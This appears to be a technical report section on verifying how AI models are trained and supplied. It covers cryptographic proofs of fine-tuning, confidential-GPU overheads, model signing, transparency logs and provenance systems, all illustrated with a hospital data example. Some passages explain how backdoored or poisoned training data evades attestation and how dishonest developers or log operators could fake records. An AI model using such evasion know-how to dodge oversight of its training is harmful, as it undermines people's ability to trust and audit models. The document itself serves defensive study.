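Checking such a proof takes much less computation than producing it. AI chips work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but many of these proofs need numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, these values would take about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, so the program handles one layer at a time to fit on a single GPU. The systems first round the model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values, so the proof covers a rounded version of the training.

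The best evidence on language models comes from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA steps, each with one training example, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. A proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, estimate that the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step. When they ran the system in 2026, proving one step of a 13-billion-parameter model with an input of 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB GPU has. They also found that checking a proof took 14% to 31% of the proving time, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported about 1.5%, or less than four seconds.

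*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, although Xia and colleagues list its model size as unreported. A laptop checked the proof of one step in 7.6 milliseconds and the proof of a whole training run in 181 milliseconds.

PAL\*M's fine-tuning runs used about 51,800 examples. If the developer proved each example as a separate step, proving would take 73 days at zkLoRA's fastest figure, not counting the commitments, and about ten days with the faster system. PAL\*M added two to eight minutes. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but the gap is large enough to make PAL\*M the practical method today. A developer might still choose the proof if the clinic chain refused to trust Intel and NVIDIA and the fine-tuning took only a few dozen steps.

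Proving that somebody trained a whole model from scratch is harder, because every weight changes in every step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014. They consider this approach impractical for large language models, so they have the developer prove the finished model's score on a test instead. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, and so can't adjust the model to the test. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, regardless of how long the training lasted. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, so a model trained on stolen patient records could pass.

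### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can also check a training run by repeating some of it. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each, along with a list of the data used. After every pass through the dataset, the trainer combines the hashes of these checkpoints in a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a public ledger. The verifier then draws segments at random, using a number that did not exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, so the trainer can't know in advance which segments the verifier will check. The verifier repeats the chosen segments and measures how far its weights are from the trainer's. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a committee repeats intervals between published training states on its own machines.

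Checking a sample of training segments needs no special hardware or heavy mathematics, but it detects fraud only with some probability. If a trainer falsified a share f of the segments and the verifier checked k of them, the chance of missing the fraud would be about (1 − f)^k. Twenty checks would miss it 12% of the time if 10% of the segments were false, and 82% of the time if 1% were. Different machines also give slightly different results for the same training step, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and a dishonest trainer can try to hide false results within that tolerance. Duddu and colleagues reject an earlier scheme of this type, called proof-of-learning, because other researchers had shown how to evade it.

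The verifier also needs the training data. That isn't a problem when the dataset is public, but the clinic chain can't repeat a training run on patient records it isn't allowed to see.

### Large models and hidden backdoors

The largest model that PAL\*M trains from scratch is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model in its experiments was already trained, and PAL\*M only adapts it with LoRA. PAL\*M also assumes that the weights fit in the memory of one GPU, whereas developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs.

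The multiset hash would suit training on several machines. If one machine read the records with the hashes 7 and 12 and another read the record with the hash 30, multiplying their partial results would again give 96. This would show that the machines had together read the whole dataset. The check would still miss a corrupted machine that sent false results to the others during training, and one such machine could spoil the shared model. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

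An attestation of fine-tuning also doesn't cover how the starting model was trained. It contains that model's hash, but if nobody attested the model's training, the clinic chain learns nothing about the data used for it. The hospital group would have the same difficulty if it suspected another company of using its records without permission. The company could use the records at an earlier stage, then present a genuine attestation for fine-tuning on a different dataset.

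Even a complete chain of attestations would not rule out a backdoor. If the hospital group's records already contain poisoned files when the group hashes them, the published reference value covers those files too, and every later check succeeds. Duddu and colleagues similarly note that an attestation can show that a developer used a training program with differential privacy, but not that the program implements it correctly. An attested evaluation would reveal the backdoor only if one of the test questions contained the trigger.

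## What does protected hardware cost in speed and scale?

PAL\*M's figures exclude the overhead of the protected hardware itself. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and the slowdown comes from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU. For inference (running a finished model), the loss in speed ranges from almost nothing to about 40%, depending mainly on the software and the length of each task. Training on eight GPUs takes about 10% to 13% longer in the best measured configurations. Training across many servers is much harder to protect, because the fastest way of moving data between them doesn't work in confidential mode.

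### Where the slowdown arises

The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a study by Confidential AI, the company behind Kettle. The researchers ran each test with and without protection on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs.

Transfers between the processor and the GPU are the first source of delay. The CVM has to encrypt everything it puts in the staging buffer, and it uses only about one processor core at a time per GPU to do so. Large transfers reached about 10 GB/s in one test and only 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. Loading the 15 GB of weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take 1.5 to 4.3 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay hardly matters if the weights then stay on the GPU for weeks.

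Confidential mode also slows commands, because it encrypts the channel that carries them. The processor gives the GPU its work in small pieces, and starting one piece, called a launch, took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. With eight GPUs in the protected group, a launch took about 31 microseconds.

GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. Encrypting this traffic reduced the speed of direct copies by 11% to 18% and increased the time for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The study reports a 10% loss of speed for all-reduce, an operation that adds up results from all the GPUs, but its measured speeds of 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it imply a loss of about 16%.

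### Short tasks and long tasks

Suppose protection adds 10 microseconds to every launch, and the GPU waits for each launch before it starts working. A 20-microsecond piece of work then takes 30 microseconds, or 50% longer, while a 2,000-microsecond piece takes 2,010, or 0.5% longer. Splitting the same 2,000 microseconds of work into 100 launches raises the total to 3,000.

Software can therefore avoid most of the delay by combining launches. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs record a sequence of GPU operations and start the whole sequence with one command. In a test program that imitated a language model producing one token, each step needed about 181 launches. Protection made the step 2.41 times as long when the program launched each operation separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph. The study suggests estimating the delay as 12 microseconds per launch. For the separate launches, this predicts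 about 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured delay was 3.7 milliseconds, so the rule gives only a rough minimum.

Serving more users at once also helps. The GPU does more work in each step, while the number of launches stays about the same.

Confidential mode also slows serving by leaving the GPU idle between steps. After each step, the serving program copies the new tokens back to the CPU. Normally the GPU begins the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode the program must wait for the copy to finish before starting the next step. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, compared with 74% without confidential mode. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread solves most of the problem. In one test, this and related changes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

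Confidential mode also disables precise GPU timers, because timing can leak secrets. Some software uses those timers to choose the fastest method for a calculation, so it may choose a slower one until somebody adapts it.

### Inference on different hardware

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a GPU, and also ran tests on NVIDIA's H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it switched between several models that did not all stay in its memory. Schambach and colleagues measured the newer H200 for their EnclaveX system. The B200 results below come from the Confidential AI study, and the B300 results are NVIDIA's own, published in 2026.

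| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor | Llama 2 | Under 10% |
| One H100 | Language model kept in GPU memory | 4–8% |
| One H100 | Several models loaded in turn | 31–41% |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, short questions and answers | 26–39% |
| One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 34–39% |
| One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters, varied lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
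| Eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| B300 server, adapted software | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1.0–7.5% |

Two of these ranges are converted from the reported figures. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31% to 41%. Schambach and colleagues report a throughput "overhead" of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. Their time between tokens rose by similar percentages, so the overhead is probably relative to the protected system's throughput. That would mean a loss of 39% and 26% of the unprotected throughput. EnclaveX itself added no measurable delay to inference, and attesting the machine and the program took about 1.2 seconds.

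The results differ mainly because the tests used different workloads and software. Loading a new model sends gigabytes of weights through the encrypted connection, while a model that stays on the GPU avoids this. The H200 test used a small model, short texts and serving software from January 2025, so the fixed delays made up a large share of each step. The improvement on a single B200 is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the adapted software ran a model nine times as large, whose longer steps would have hidden more of the delay anyway. The drop in time per token is better evidence that the changes work.

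NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its table shows 92.5% to 99%, averaging about 96%. Losses were smallest with 8,192-token inputs, which give the GPU more work per request than the 1,024-token inputs in the other half of the test.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the slowdown from confidential computing depends most on the length of the answer. The model first reads the whole input at once, while the GPUs exchange large intermediate results. It then writes the answer token by token, and the exchanges are much smaller. On eight B200s, confidential computing reduced MiniMax-M2.7's throughput by 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens, but by only 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. A clinic that sends a patient's file and gets back a one-line drug warning would therefore see one of the larger slowdowns.

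Using fewer GPUs can reduce the performance loss from protection. When the researchers split MiniMax-M2.7 across four GPUs instead of eight, the loss fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four protected GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. They also recommend dividing the work so that the GPUs don't have to combine results in every layer. With 32,000-token inputs, a model divided this way lost 1.9%, while one that combined results in its attention layers lost 14.5%. These were different models on different numbers of GPUs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

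A small model may not need a GPU. On one Intel processor, the smaller protected Llama 2 models produced text faster than people usually read. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, did not fit in one processor's memory and was slower than reading speed on two. Chrapek and colleagues measured a TDX overhead of 12% to 24% when inference used two processors, because the connection between them is also encrypted and the software placed data in memory inefficiently.

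### Training on several GPUs

Training requires more communication between GPUs than inference does. In one common method, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Each GPU calculates gradients, the directions in which its examples would change the weights. The GPUs then combine their gradients before the next step.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protection made this method 8.68 times as slow on average with four GPUs. For GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, the factor was 41.6. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, and each encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If n GPUs make k such exchanges in a training step, each one performs this many cryptographic operations:

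operations = 4 × k × (n − 1)

Training ResNet-50, a small image classifier, involved five gradient exchanges per step, so each of the four GPUs performed 60 operations. GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations per GPU. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger blocks reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times.

The Confidential AI study found far lower costs on eight B200s:

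| Model and number format | Seconds per step, unprotected | Seconds per step, protected | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. The study attributes all the added time to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. It explains the 24% by saying that 8-bit training steps are shorter, so communication takes up a larger share of each one. But the 8-bit steps in its table are longer than the 16-bit ones, with or without protection, so the explanation doesn't fit the data.

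The gap between the two studies probably comes mostly from how they encrypted the traffic. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with programs running on the GPUs. They checked the imitation against a single protected H100, so the check did not cover traffic between GPUs, the source of the slowdown. The B200 study used NVIDIA's actual NVLink encryption. The workloads also differed, as GPT-2-XL processed only one example per GPU in each step and so did little computation relative to the communication between GPUs.

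The B200 figures are therefore the better guide to current hardware, although they come from one server and three configurations. Lee and colleagues' result is still a warning about training methods that send many small messages.

### Beyond one server

Up to eight Blackwell GPUs can serve one CVM, with encrypted NVLink traffic, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, also has an eight-GPU mode, but it leaves NVLink unencrypted, so someone who could tap those connections inside the server could read the data. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one Blackwell B200 per CVM, but its later *Release Notes* list support for several.

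Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU. On both machines, the data passes through the slow encrypted connection between processor and GPU.

The Confidential AI study did not measure this route, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose two servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model, split across eight GPUs. If each gradient takes two bytes, every GPU must send about 10 GB and receive about 10 GB. At 10 GB/s, that takes about one second in each direction, compared with 15.8 seconds for a protected step. With many servers, the usual ring method would almost double the data each GPU transfers. Overlapping the transfers with computation could hide some of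 the delay, while shorter steps or a slower network would make the delay a larger share of each step.

New connections between processors and devices could remove the need to pass data through unprotected memory. They use a standard called TDISP, which lets a CVM verify a device and then give it direct access to protected memory, while the hardware encrypts the connection. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected area.

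Adoption has been slow. In 2025, Intel said that its Xeon 6 processors already had the hardware for TDX Connect and that it expected the software later that year. Schambach and colleagues reported in 2026 that NVIDIA did not yet support either company's version. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8* describes a system from NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, that still uses an encrypted staging buffer.

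NVIDIA's larger Rubin system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE. The company says the protection covers the processors, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA makes both kinds of chip, so customers would depend on one company for both. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced that CoreWeave had become the first AI cloud to validate the system. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the whole rack, but this is a vendor's claim, not a benchmark result.

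Even 72 GPUs are few compared with a large AI cluster. NVIDIA describes a planned site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 382 racks of 72. A cluster can run many jobs at once, so this is not the size of a single training run, but 72 GPUs would also be few for pretraining a large model. In the 16-bit test, each protected B200 performed about 550 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a pretraining run of 10^25 operations would take about 72 years on eight GPUs and about eight years on 72.

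Developers would therefore have to join many protected groups, each with its own attestation and encryption keys. *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (Egan, 2025) lists efficient attestation, key management and secure connections among the problems security researchers still have to solve for clusters.

### Which stages can run protected today

Inference is the easiest stage to protect. With adapted software and a model that stays in GPU memory, the clinic chain can expect to lose a few percent of throughput, or perhaps 15% if the answers are very short. With unmodified software, the loss could exceed a third, so the chain should ask its provider whether it runs adapted software.

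Evaluation is also practical because it is mostly inference. Multiple-choice tests produce short answers, but the developer can process many questions together and doesn't need each result immediately.

Fine-tuning is practical if the model and its training data fit on one server. The tests with 41 billion parameters cover full training steps, which are at least as demanding as fine-tuning all the weights of a model that size. If the run takes 13% longer and the hourly price stays the same, a $10,000 job costs $11,300. LoRA exchanges fewer gradients, so it may slow down less.

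A developer can also pretrain a small model on one protected server. Pretraining a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, would require sending gradients between hundreds or thousands of protected groups over connections that are still slow. For now, a hospital group that insists on protected hardware can use it to adapt a downloaded model, but will probably have to accept a model that was pretrained without hardware evidence.

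## How do separate proofs become one record from data to deployment?

By the time the developer delivers its weights, the hospital group has published a hash of its records, a build service has attested the training program, and the training CVM has attested the fine-tuning run. Each proof covers one step. The clinic chain can join them by matching hashes, because the output of one step should be an input of the next. Even if the hashes match, a step may be missing or someone may have replaced a record later, so the clinic chain also needs a list of the expected steps and a log that exposes changes to the records.

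### What each kind of record proves

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) divides claims about a model into three kinds. Integrity claims state the model's hash, provenance claims state the process and inputs that produced it, and property claims state other facts about it, such as a test score. A signature identifies who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. The clinic chain decides whose claims it will accept before checking the signatures.

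| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | These are the files the signer released | How the signer made them |
| Build provenance (SLSA) | A build service made this program from this source | Whether the source is safe |
| Layout and links (in-toto) | Authorized parties performed the required steps in order | Whether each party reported its step honestly |
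| AI bill of materials | Which datasets, models, software and settings went into a model | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Transparency log | Somebody registered this record, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the record was true |
| TEE attestation | A measured program read these inputs and wrote these outputs | Whether the program and the inputs were any good |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a format for build records and a set of increasingly strict requirements. At level 1, a build record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the code it builds.

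In-toto covers the order of the steps. A project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, who may perform each one, and how files should pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record, called a link, that contains the hashes of its input and output files. If the layout requires data cleaning before training and the link for cleaning is missing, the check fails, even if every other link is valid.

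An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. Two standards for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. If someone discovers a poisoned dataset, a company can search its inventories for every model that was trained on it. But an inventory can be wrong. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIBoMGen* that a tool that compiles an inventory from a model's public description after the upload can't detect that the developer trained the model on data other than what the description states.

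### Signing a whole model

A model is usually a folder of files, with the weights, configuration and tokenizer stored separately. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine weights from one release with a tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, prevents this by having the signing program hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest. To verify the model, the clinic chain checks that signature, hashes its own copies of the files and compares those hashes with the manifest.

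Hashing files separately lets a computer process several at once, and very large files can be hashed in pieces. Users can also download and check only the files they need, such as one format when a hub offers the same weights in two. The checking program should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because otherwise an attacker could add a malicious script to the folder.

A developer who signs everything with one long-lived key has to protect it for years. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the developer instead logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate for a new key. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes. The developer signs the model and discards the key, and a public log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. OMS works with both methods.

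The Coalition recommends signing the weights as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter them during any delay. An attested training run gives stronger protection, because the CVM hashes the weights before they leave protected memory.

### How a log exposes later changes

Transparency logs use the same Merkle trees that Kettle uses for build inputs. Suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the developer has just registered its fine-tuning record as entry 7. The log operator computes the tree's root and signs it. The developer gets a receipt containing three other hashes from the tree: h6 for entry 6, h45 for entries 4 and 5 together, and h0123 for the first four entries. Anyone with the record and the receipt can compute:

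h67 = H(h6 || h7)

h4567 = H(h45 || h67)

root = H(h0123 || h4567)

To check that a record is in the log, a verifier combines the record's hash with the hashes in its receipt. If the result matches the signed root, the record is in the log. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* gives an example of such a receipt. The number of hashes in a receipt grows with the logarithm of the number of log entries, so a log with a million entries needs about 20.

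If the operator later alters entry 2, h0123 changes and so does the root, so the developer's receipt no longer matches the tree. The operator can also prove that the log has only grown. Someone who saved the root when the log had four entries already has h0123. The operator supplies h4567, and if hashing the two together gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Somebody has to keep old roots or receipts and check them against the current tree, because the tree doesn't prevent tampering.

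*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) proposes using Merkle trees to combine proofs about the parts of an AI system. Its algorithm sorts the hashes first so that the order of the parts doesn't affect the root, whereas a log has to preserve the order of its entries. When the number of hashes is odd, the algorithm pairs the last one with itself. The lists (a, b, c) and (a, b, c, c) therefore have the same root, so a system using this algorithm would also need to record the number of items.

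Rekor is Sigstore's log for signatures. NVIDIA's AICR project records its signatures there by default so that nobody can produce one secretly, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. The IETF's SCITT architecture extends the idea to any signed statement about a product, such as an audit report or a bill of materials. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists it as a proposed standard from June 2026. Registration proves who issued a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is accurate. Issuers can also register only some of their statements, so the IETF advises users to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust.

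### Atlas: linking the steps

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, combine many of these tools with TEEs. Their system, from Intel Labs, follows a model from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. A program called the attestation client runs in the cloud operator's system and does the following at each step:

1. It hashes every artifact that enters the step and asks a verification service to check it.
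2. It records the settings and the changes to the data or weights while the step runs in a TEE.
3. It hashes the outputs and signs a transformation record with a key generated in the TEE.
4. It sends the record to a transparency log.

The record contains the hash of the earlier record for each input:

record = signature(input hashes, output hashes, system measurements, hashes of the inputs' records)

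If the developer later edits the data-preparation record to hide a dataset, the record's new hash won't match the one in the fine-tuning record. The developer would also have to forge the fine-tuning record, the evaluation record and every record after that, and the originals would still be in the log.

Atlas's verification service first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the artifact's hash matches its reference value. If so, it checks the TEE evidence to confirm that the right system performed the right operations. It then follows the embedded hashes back through the model's history, as far as the verifier's policy requires. A policy that stops after one step would miss a problem in the original data. The service saves its results, so when only one artifact changes, it doesn't have to recheck everything.

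The prototype works with Kubeflow, a common program for managing machine-learning jobs, and runs on Intel TDX. It stores its records in the C2PA format, originally designed for photos and videos, and uses an extended version of Rekor as its log. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on two fine-tuning projects. One adapted BERT, a small language model, and prepared it for deployment. The other adapted BGE rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, using the base models Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B on Intel Xeon processors.

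Atlas added less than 8% to the training time in every test, mostly from creating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary and plan more extensive ones. The projects tested were small by current standards, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how much time Atlas would add for larger models. In the prototype, the verification service is part of the same component that creates the records. The clinic chain would have to run its own verification service to check the records independently.

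Chantasantitam and colleagues criticize Atlas for leaving GPU execution outside the TEE's protection, so a GPU could return false results without contradicting the record. They also object that hashing whole files exposes Atlas to the time-of-check to time-of-use attack that PAL\*M's multiset hash prevents. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge the GPU problem and expect confidential GPUs to help. The two designs fit together fairly well because PAL\*M produces stronger evidence for a single operation and Atlas links operations into a history. A combined system could put PAL\*M's evidence in Atlas's transformation records. Neither design covers training spread over many servers.

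### A locked-down platform instead of a TEE

Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University object that Atlas needs special hardware, which limits where it can run. They also say Atlas is hard to integrate with existing systems, although the Kubeflow prototype needed no major changes to the two test projects. Their alternative, AIBoMGen, relies on a training platform that doesn't let its users run any code. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform trains the model with a fixed program, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto link and a CycloneDX inventory. Because the platform observes the training directly, the developer can't write a false inventory.

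Creating the inventory took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The main drawback for users is limited flexibility, because the prototype supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, and only the platform's operators can add new training methods. AIBoMGen covers only the training step and can't yet link inventories into a longer history.

Whoever runs the platform can read the training data and can forge any record, because a single platform key signs them all. In the hospital example, the other parties don't trust the cloud operator, so AIBoMGen would help only if a neutral party ran it. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. They also plan to run the training program in a TEE, which could let developers use more of their own code.

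### A gate at the entrance

Records offer no protection unless the clinic chain's software checks them before loading a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every artifact must pass before a company trains with it or deploys it. The gate checks the file format, scans for malicious code, and verifies signatures and provenance. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the artifact and records the reasons.

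In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model whose files can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team can convert the files to a safer format, ask the publisher for a signature, or load the model in an isolated test environment. If the model then tries to contact an unknown server, the gate blocks it.

The gate verifies signatures only when they exist, and its "attestations" are signed claims that need not come from a TEE. A company could configure it to require hardware evidence, but today that would exclude almost every public model. The paper presents a position and a plan for testing it, but no results yet. Tan and colleagues intend to measure how much work quarantined models create for staff. This could decide whether the gate is practical, because a company that quarantines most of its downloads will be tempted to approve them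 without reviewing them.

### The hospital example from end to end

Suppose the parties use a combination of these tools. Before work starts, the hospital group, the developer and the clinic chain agree on an in-toto layout with three steps:

preparation: D0 → D1

fine-tuning: D1 and B → W

evaluation: W and T → score

D0 is the hospital group's original dataset and D1 the cleaned version. B is the downloaded base model, W the finished weights and T the test set. One audited image contains the programs for all three steps. At the end, the clinic chain receives the weights and the following records, each with a log receipt:

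| Record | Who or what signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | All three parties | Required steps, their order and the permitted signers |
| Dataset manifest | Hospital group | Hash of D0, sources and terms of use |
| Base model signature | Publisher of the base model | Hash of B |
| Build record | Hardware of the build machine | Hash of the source code and measurement of the image |
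| Preparation record | Hardware of the training machine | Image measurement, hashes of D0 and D1 |
| Fine-tuning record | Hardware of the training machine | Image measurement, settings, hashes of D1, B and W |
| Evaluation record | Hardware of the training machine | Image measurement, hashes of W and T, score |
| Release signature | Developer | Hashes of W and the other files in the release |

The clinic chain never receives D0 or D1. It checks the records in this order:

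1. **Signatures and receipts.** Every record has a valid signature from a permitted signer and a valid receipt. There is no point in reading a record's contents before this.
2. **Files.** The downloaded files match the hashes in the release signature.
3. **Machines and programs.** The hardware evidence is genuine and the firmware recent enough. The image measurement matches the build record, and the source code in the build record is the version the auditors read.
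4. **Links.** D0 matches the hospital group's manifest, B matches the publisher's signature, and T matches the agreed test set. D1 is the same in the preparation and fine-tuning records, and W is the same in the fine-tuning, evaluation and release records.
5. **Completeness.** The records cover every step in the layout, in the right order.
6. **Policy.** The score is high enough, the settings are the agreed ones, and nobody has withdrawn any of the records.

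The following table shows where each kind of swap comes to light:

| What somebody swaps | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The hospital group's records, before preparation | 4: the hash of D0 differs from the manifest |
| The cleaned records, before fine-tuning | 4: D1 differs between the two records |
| The training program | 3: the image measurement is wrong |
| The program's source code, before the build | 3: the build record contains an unaudited version |
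| The weights, on the hub | 2: the files don't match the release signature |
| The weights, by the developer before signing | 4: W differs from the fine-tuning record |
| The test set, for an easier one | 4: T is not the agreed test set |
| The cleaning step, by leaving it out | 5: there is no preparation record |
| The cleaning step, by using a record from another project | 4: the hashes of D0 and D1 don't match |

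The developer's signature detects only the swap on the hub. If the developer secretly trains the weights further after the evaluation and signs the result, the signature is still valid, and only the fine-tuning and evaluation records reveal the change.

All six checks would pass despite several problems. The misfiled penicillin allergies were already in D0 when the hospital group hashed it. The base model has a signature but no training record, so anyone checking its history has to trust the publisher about how it was trained. The developer could have fine-tuned 20 models and registered only the best one, unless the hospital group's key broker limited the number of runs. An attacker with a stolen chip key could forge the hardware evidence.

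### Reference values and rival histories

The example works because the reference values come from different parties. The hospital group vouches for the dataset, the publisher for the base model, independent auditors for the source code and the chip makers for their firmware. If the developer supplied all of them, it could invent a dataset, publish its hash as "the hospital records" and produce a complete set of matching records. Atlas keeps its reference values in the transparency log and assumes that the log's operator maintains them correctly. The hospital group would be safer signing its own value so that the operator can't change it.

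Model vendors or independent organizations could run the log. Sigstore runs a public Rekor server and aims for 99.5% availability, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month. An outage would delay new entries, but the clinic chain can check existing receipts offline. Under the IETF design, the developer can register the same record with several logs and attach all the receipts, and the clinic chain can choose which logs it trusts.

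A dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different parties, which the IETF calls equivocation. For example, the operator might be working with the developer, who has used the hospital group's records for a second, forbidden model. The operator could show that model's buyer a log in which entry 40 is the fine-tuning record, and show the hospital group a log in which entry 40 is something harmless. Both versions have a valid tree, valid receipts and a signed root, so neither the buyer nor the hospital group can detect the fraud alone.

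If the two compare roots for logs of the same length, they will see that the operator signed two different roots, and they can show these to anyone as proof that the operator cheated. If one log is longer, they can ask the operator to prove that it extends the shorter one, which the operator can't do.

But a hospital group and a stranger's customer have no reason to talk to each other. Independent organizations called witnesses solve this problem by signing each new root after checking that it extends the previous one. If users accept only roots with enough witness signatures, the operator needs the witnesses' help to maintain a second history. *Rekor v2*, Sigstore's announcement of the redesigned log's first test version, listed built-in witnessing as not yet implemented. Sigstore has since released Rekor v2 for general use, and its lower running cost may encourage more organizations to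 operate logs.

The developer also has to check the log for signatures it didn't make. Otherwise, a thief could sign a malicious model with the developer's account, and the entry could go unnoticed even though it is public.

### Keeping trade secrets out of the record

The clinic chain can check the links from the hashes alone, and developers can also keep the records private. SCITT lets an issuer register only the hash of a sensitive statement and show the full text to selected people, who can confirm that it matches the hash. A Merkle tree, as used in Kettle, lets the developer reveal a single item from a record.

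A hash doesn't hide something that is easy to guess. Tan and colleagues propose recording a hash of the training settings. If the developer chose from 20 learning rates, 10 batch sizes and 5 optimizers, a competitor who knew the format could hash all 1,000 combinations and see which one matched. The proposed hash also covers the run's random seed, but this prevents guessing only if the seed is long and secret. The usual remedy is to add a long random value before hashing and give that value only to authorized checkers. The hospital group needs the same precaution if it publishes a separate hash for each patient, because someone who knows most of a patient's file could test guesses about the rest.

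The IETF warns that the timing of the entries may also let an observer work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. A competitor might see 12 fine-tuning records in a week and conclude that a release is near.

If even the hashes reveal too much, an auditor can examine the complete records privately and publish a signed verdict. The clinic chain must then trust the auditor but needs to check only one record.

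### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Providers have to describe how they developed the system, which third-party models they used, where the training data came from, and how they selected, labeled and cleaned it. They also have to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The preparation, fine-tuning and evaluation records would supply much of this information.

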